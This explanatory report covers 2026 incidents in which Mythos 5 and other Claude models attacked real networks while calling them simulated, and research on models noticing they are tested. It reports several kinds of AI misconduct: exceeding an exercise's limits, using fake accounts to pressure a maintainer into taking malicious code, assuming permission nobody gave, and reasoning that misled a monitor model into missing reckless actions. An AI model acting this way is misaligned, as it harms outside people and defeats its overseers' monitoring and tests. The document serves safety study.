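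Signs like these aren't really independent, because a perfect copy of the internet would produce all of them. But such a copy becomes less plausible with every service it would have to include. Mythos 5 tried many email providers, then looked for a phone number, and then for money to pay for one. Anthropic thinks many of these steps are unlikely to be part of a capture-the-flag exercise, and it is hard to see why anyone would build working copies of so many services for a single test.

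Anthropic suspects that training biases its models towards assuming they are in a simulation. Many of its training environments are simulations, so a model that makes this assumption when in doubt will often be right during training. However, Anthropic found no single cause for what Mythos 5 did.

### What the models made of the signs

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (9 September 2026) withdrew much of the July explanation. The company wrote that it should not have relied only on what its models said to make such strong claims about what they believed. A wider search of about 481 million records also confirmed a fourth incident, from January 2026, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 treated strangers' machines as part of the exercise, though it never described its surroundings as simulated. It tried eight times to give up, but the command for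 ending the task didn't work.

To test whether the models could recognise a real network at all, Anthropic showed separate copies of each model the results that the original had received during its run. The copies saw one result at a time and had to judge whether it came from a real or simulated system.

| Model | Results read as real during the run | Results read as real by separate copies |
|---|---|---|
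| Mythos 5 | 1% | 79% |
| Research model | 31% | 66% |

The research model's figures cover only the period when it was testing its surroundings. Mythos 5 never ran systematic tests. It described 72% of the results as part of the simulation and didn't say whether another 27% were.

Both models could therefore recognise signs of the real internet. But the copies saw each result without the earlier context, including the instruction that there was no internet access. Part of the gap may exist because the models reasonably relied on that instruction. Giving the copies the instruction along with each result would show how much of the gap is due to bias.

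Other results for Mythos 5 are harder to excuse. Anthropic paused the record of its run at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after settling on its plan, the model admitted in up to 88% of its answers that they might. By action 250, when it had seen much more of the real internet, the figure was about 15%. It also admitted possible harm 27% of the time when the question came as a private note that its operators would not read, compared with 13% otherwise.

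These admissions hardly affected its behaviour. Anthropic reran Mythos 5 from the point where it was about to commit to the plan, adding clearer signs that the network was real. The share of replays in which it said that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead in about 45% of replays with or without the added signs. It gave up its original route only when the output included an explicit statement that the machine was on the public internet. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to publish the package in 22% of replays.

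A reminder to stay within the exercise stopped the model 90% of the time if it came immediately before the next action, but only 40% if it came three turns earlier. Anthropic suspects that the model's own recent activity made it more likely to continue. Sinha and colleagues similarly found that, on a much simpler task, ordinary LLMs made more errors when their history already contained errors.

Anthropic also examined Mythos 5's activations with a tool that turns them into sentences. For 44 of the 234 actions where the model called its surroundings simulated, the tool's output suggested the surroundings were real. Its sentences can contain made-up details, so Anthropic treats this as only a weak hint that the model had doubts it didn't write down.

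The research model's behaviour depended more on what it concluded. It stopped in every replay when Anthropic inserted a statement into its reasoning that the company was real, and in none when the statement was that the internet was simulated. Without an inserted statement, it wrongly decided that the internet was a simulation in 75% of replays of its testing period. The good behaviour that encouraged Anthropic in July was partly luck, because the model stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of replays from the moment when it had originally recognised the company. If every further ten actions gave it the same independent chance, it would have about a 43% chance of stopping within a hundred, but if a model that has carried on once tends to do so again, it might never stop.

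### A misjudgement or a reasonable belief?

Opus 4.7 fits neither explanation, since it recognised that the company was real. When Anthropic questioned it at points during the attack, it said so in 89% of its answers, but in 75% it also said it had permission to enter. Anthropic then changed what the model saw just before it acted.

| What Anthropic added | Replays in which Opus 4.7 used the real company's system |
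|---|---|
| Nothing | 69% |
| A record showing an established business | 67% |
| A banner saying that access was not permitted | 23% |
| A note from the operator forbidding access | 0% |

Evidence about permission made a large difference, but more evidence that the company was real made none. When Anthropic asked who had given permission, the model admitted every time that nobody had. Its mistake resembles that of the vending-machine agents that accepted forged board minutes, except that here nobody forged anything. The model assumed it had permission, though it could have questioned that assumption.

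The explanation that a model reasonably believed it was in a simulation fits the research model best, at least at first. A false instruction and some misleading signs suggested a simulation, and the model tried to check. But it held evidence that the network was real to a higher standard than evidence that it was simulated, and admitted this when Anthropic asked. The explanation fits Mythos 5 poorly, because its actions changed little as its stated belief weakened and strengthened. Better recognition of real networks would probably have helped the research model more than it would have helped Mythos 5.

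Copies of the same models judged most of the results correctly, so none of this supports the sceptics' claim that these systems cannot tell real from fake. It does show that a model may fail to use this ability when the correct answer would end its task. Anthropic found a milder version of the problem in training, where models argued their way around a rule in roughly 2% to 4% of episodes.

Mythos 5's reasoning also misled a second AI. Anthropic gave the record of the incident to a monitor, another Claude model that looks for reckless behaviour. The monitor flagged about 50% of the actions when it couldn't read Mythos 5's reasoning, but only about 1% when it could, because it was persuaded by Mythos 5's repeated statements that nothing was real.

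### A British incident and METR's review

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, had a similar incident in July 2026. Mythos 5 was supposed to retrieve a secret from a simulated network but tried to get malicious code into a real software project, using fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) says the model went beyond the exercise in 9 of AISI's 43 runs. AISI had deliberately switched on internet access, so a faulty connection cannot explain this incident.

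Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the exercise for AISI. Mythos 5 often used invalid arguments to conclude that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The Indian Express reports in *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* that the invalid arguments never led Mythos 5 to conclude that a target was real. If these were honest mistakes, some of them would probably have led to that conclusion.

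The problem was unusually strong in this model. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that when Anthropic replayed the British run from one point, Mythos 5 began the attack 83% of the time, while three other models did so between 0% and 13% of the time. But Järviniemi and colleagues found similar behaviour in models from several companies.

Outside confirmation of Anthropic's account is still missing. In September the company announced that METR would investigate the four incidents for an initial eight weeks, with access to its staff and to a wide range of transcripts. METR does not appear to have published findings by mid-November. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assess a different document for METR and had only that document to work from.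 METR's report of 5 November on how Anthropic uses AI in its own research is also separate from the investigation, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

### Models that notice a test

In the opposite situation, a model is being tested and recognises that it is. Researchers call this ability evaluation awareness. They measure it by showing a model transcripts of tests and of ordinary use and asking it which are tests.

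*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) puts up to five questions to the model about each transcript. One is whether the conversation seems to have emerged naturally or according to a plan. If four of the five answers point to a test, the transcript scores 0.8. As with image detectors, AUROC measures how well these scores separate tests from real use, and guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

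Needham and colleagues made the first systematic measurement in 2025, using 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources. The best of their nine models scored 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of agents at work. Li and colleagues tested 12 models on 746 newer transcripts, and scores ranged from 0.76, for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5, to 0.89, for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than its predecessors. The two studies used different transcripts, so the rise from 0.83 to 0.89 doesn't measure progress.

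The choice of questions and the choice of transcripts can both distort these scores. Needham and colleagues picked questions that worked well on GPT-4.1, and Li and colleagues found that using a fixed set of questions can lower another model's AUROC by up to 0.08. Real transcripts usually contain answers from many models. In one comparison, every model rated transcripts by Claude Opus 4.5 as most like ordinary use. Which model had written a transcript accounted for about 11% of the variation in scores, although it should have made no difference. A model can therefore gain or lose points by reacting to another model's style, much as an image detector can learn to recognise compression.

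A good score shows that a model can spot a test when someone asks, but not whether it considers the possibility unprompted while working. Researchers can search its written reasoning for remarks about being tested. Li and colleagues cite an Anthropic report in which the rate of such remarks rose from 20% to 80% over the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5. But this method misses whatever the model doesn't write down. Ordinary LLMs mention being in a test less than 1% of the time, yet their behaviour doesn't clearly show that they are unaware of it.

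A third method uses probes like those that found planned rhymes. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that probes could separate test prompts from ordinary ones in all six models it examined, with an AUROC above 0.7. Models seem to use this information, since Li and colleagues cite several experiments in which changing the relevant activations changed how safely a model behaved.

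### Why noticing a test weakens it

Suppose a model acts harmfully in 1% of the situations it classifies as tests and 10% of those it classifies as real. If it recognises 90% of tests, it will act harmfully in 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 10% = 1.9% of them. If it mistakes 20% of real situations for tests, it will act harmfully in 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 1% = 8.2% of real situations, more than four times the rate measured in tests.

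A test can also overstate harm, because a model may behave worse when it thinks that nobody can get hurt. With the two rates of harm swapped, testers would measure 9.1% and the rate in use would be 2.8%. Correcting a test result therefore requires knowing how often the model recognises a test and how its behaviour changes when it believes it is in one.

Anthropic rebuilt the capture-the-flag exercise with a simulated internet. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. In every harmful run, the model correctly treated at least part of the situation as fake. The newer models may have become more careful, but the exercise can't show how they would behave on a real network that they mistook for a simulation. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI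 and Anthropic disagree about whether newer models did better in the British scenario because of improved training or because they noticed they were being tested.

The same doubt applies to Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November. In a deliberately weakened test environment, it used passwords or files from outside the permitted area in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. But Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 and its sister model, Fable 5.2, were also more likely than any other recent Claude model to voice suspicion that they were being tested. Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict.

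Testers can supplement such results with records of real use. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's assessment of the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, it agreed that the risk was very low, but said it would have been less confident if the public had not already been using the model for weeks without a major incident. Such evidence is available only after release, and a few weeks of it is little help in judging how a model behaves in rare situations.

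Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers treat harmful behaviour as important evidence even when the model writes that it is in a simulation. Mythos 5 wrote the same thing while on the real internet, so a tester who discounted harmful acts whenever the model made this claim would have missed the behaviour that later affected real companies.
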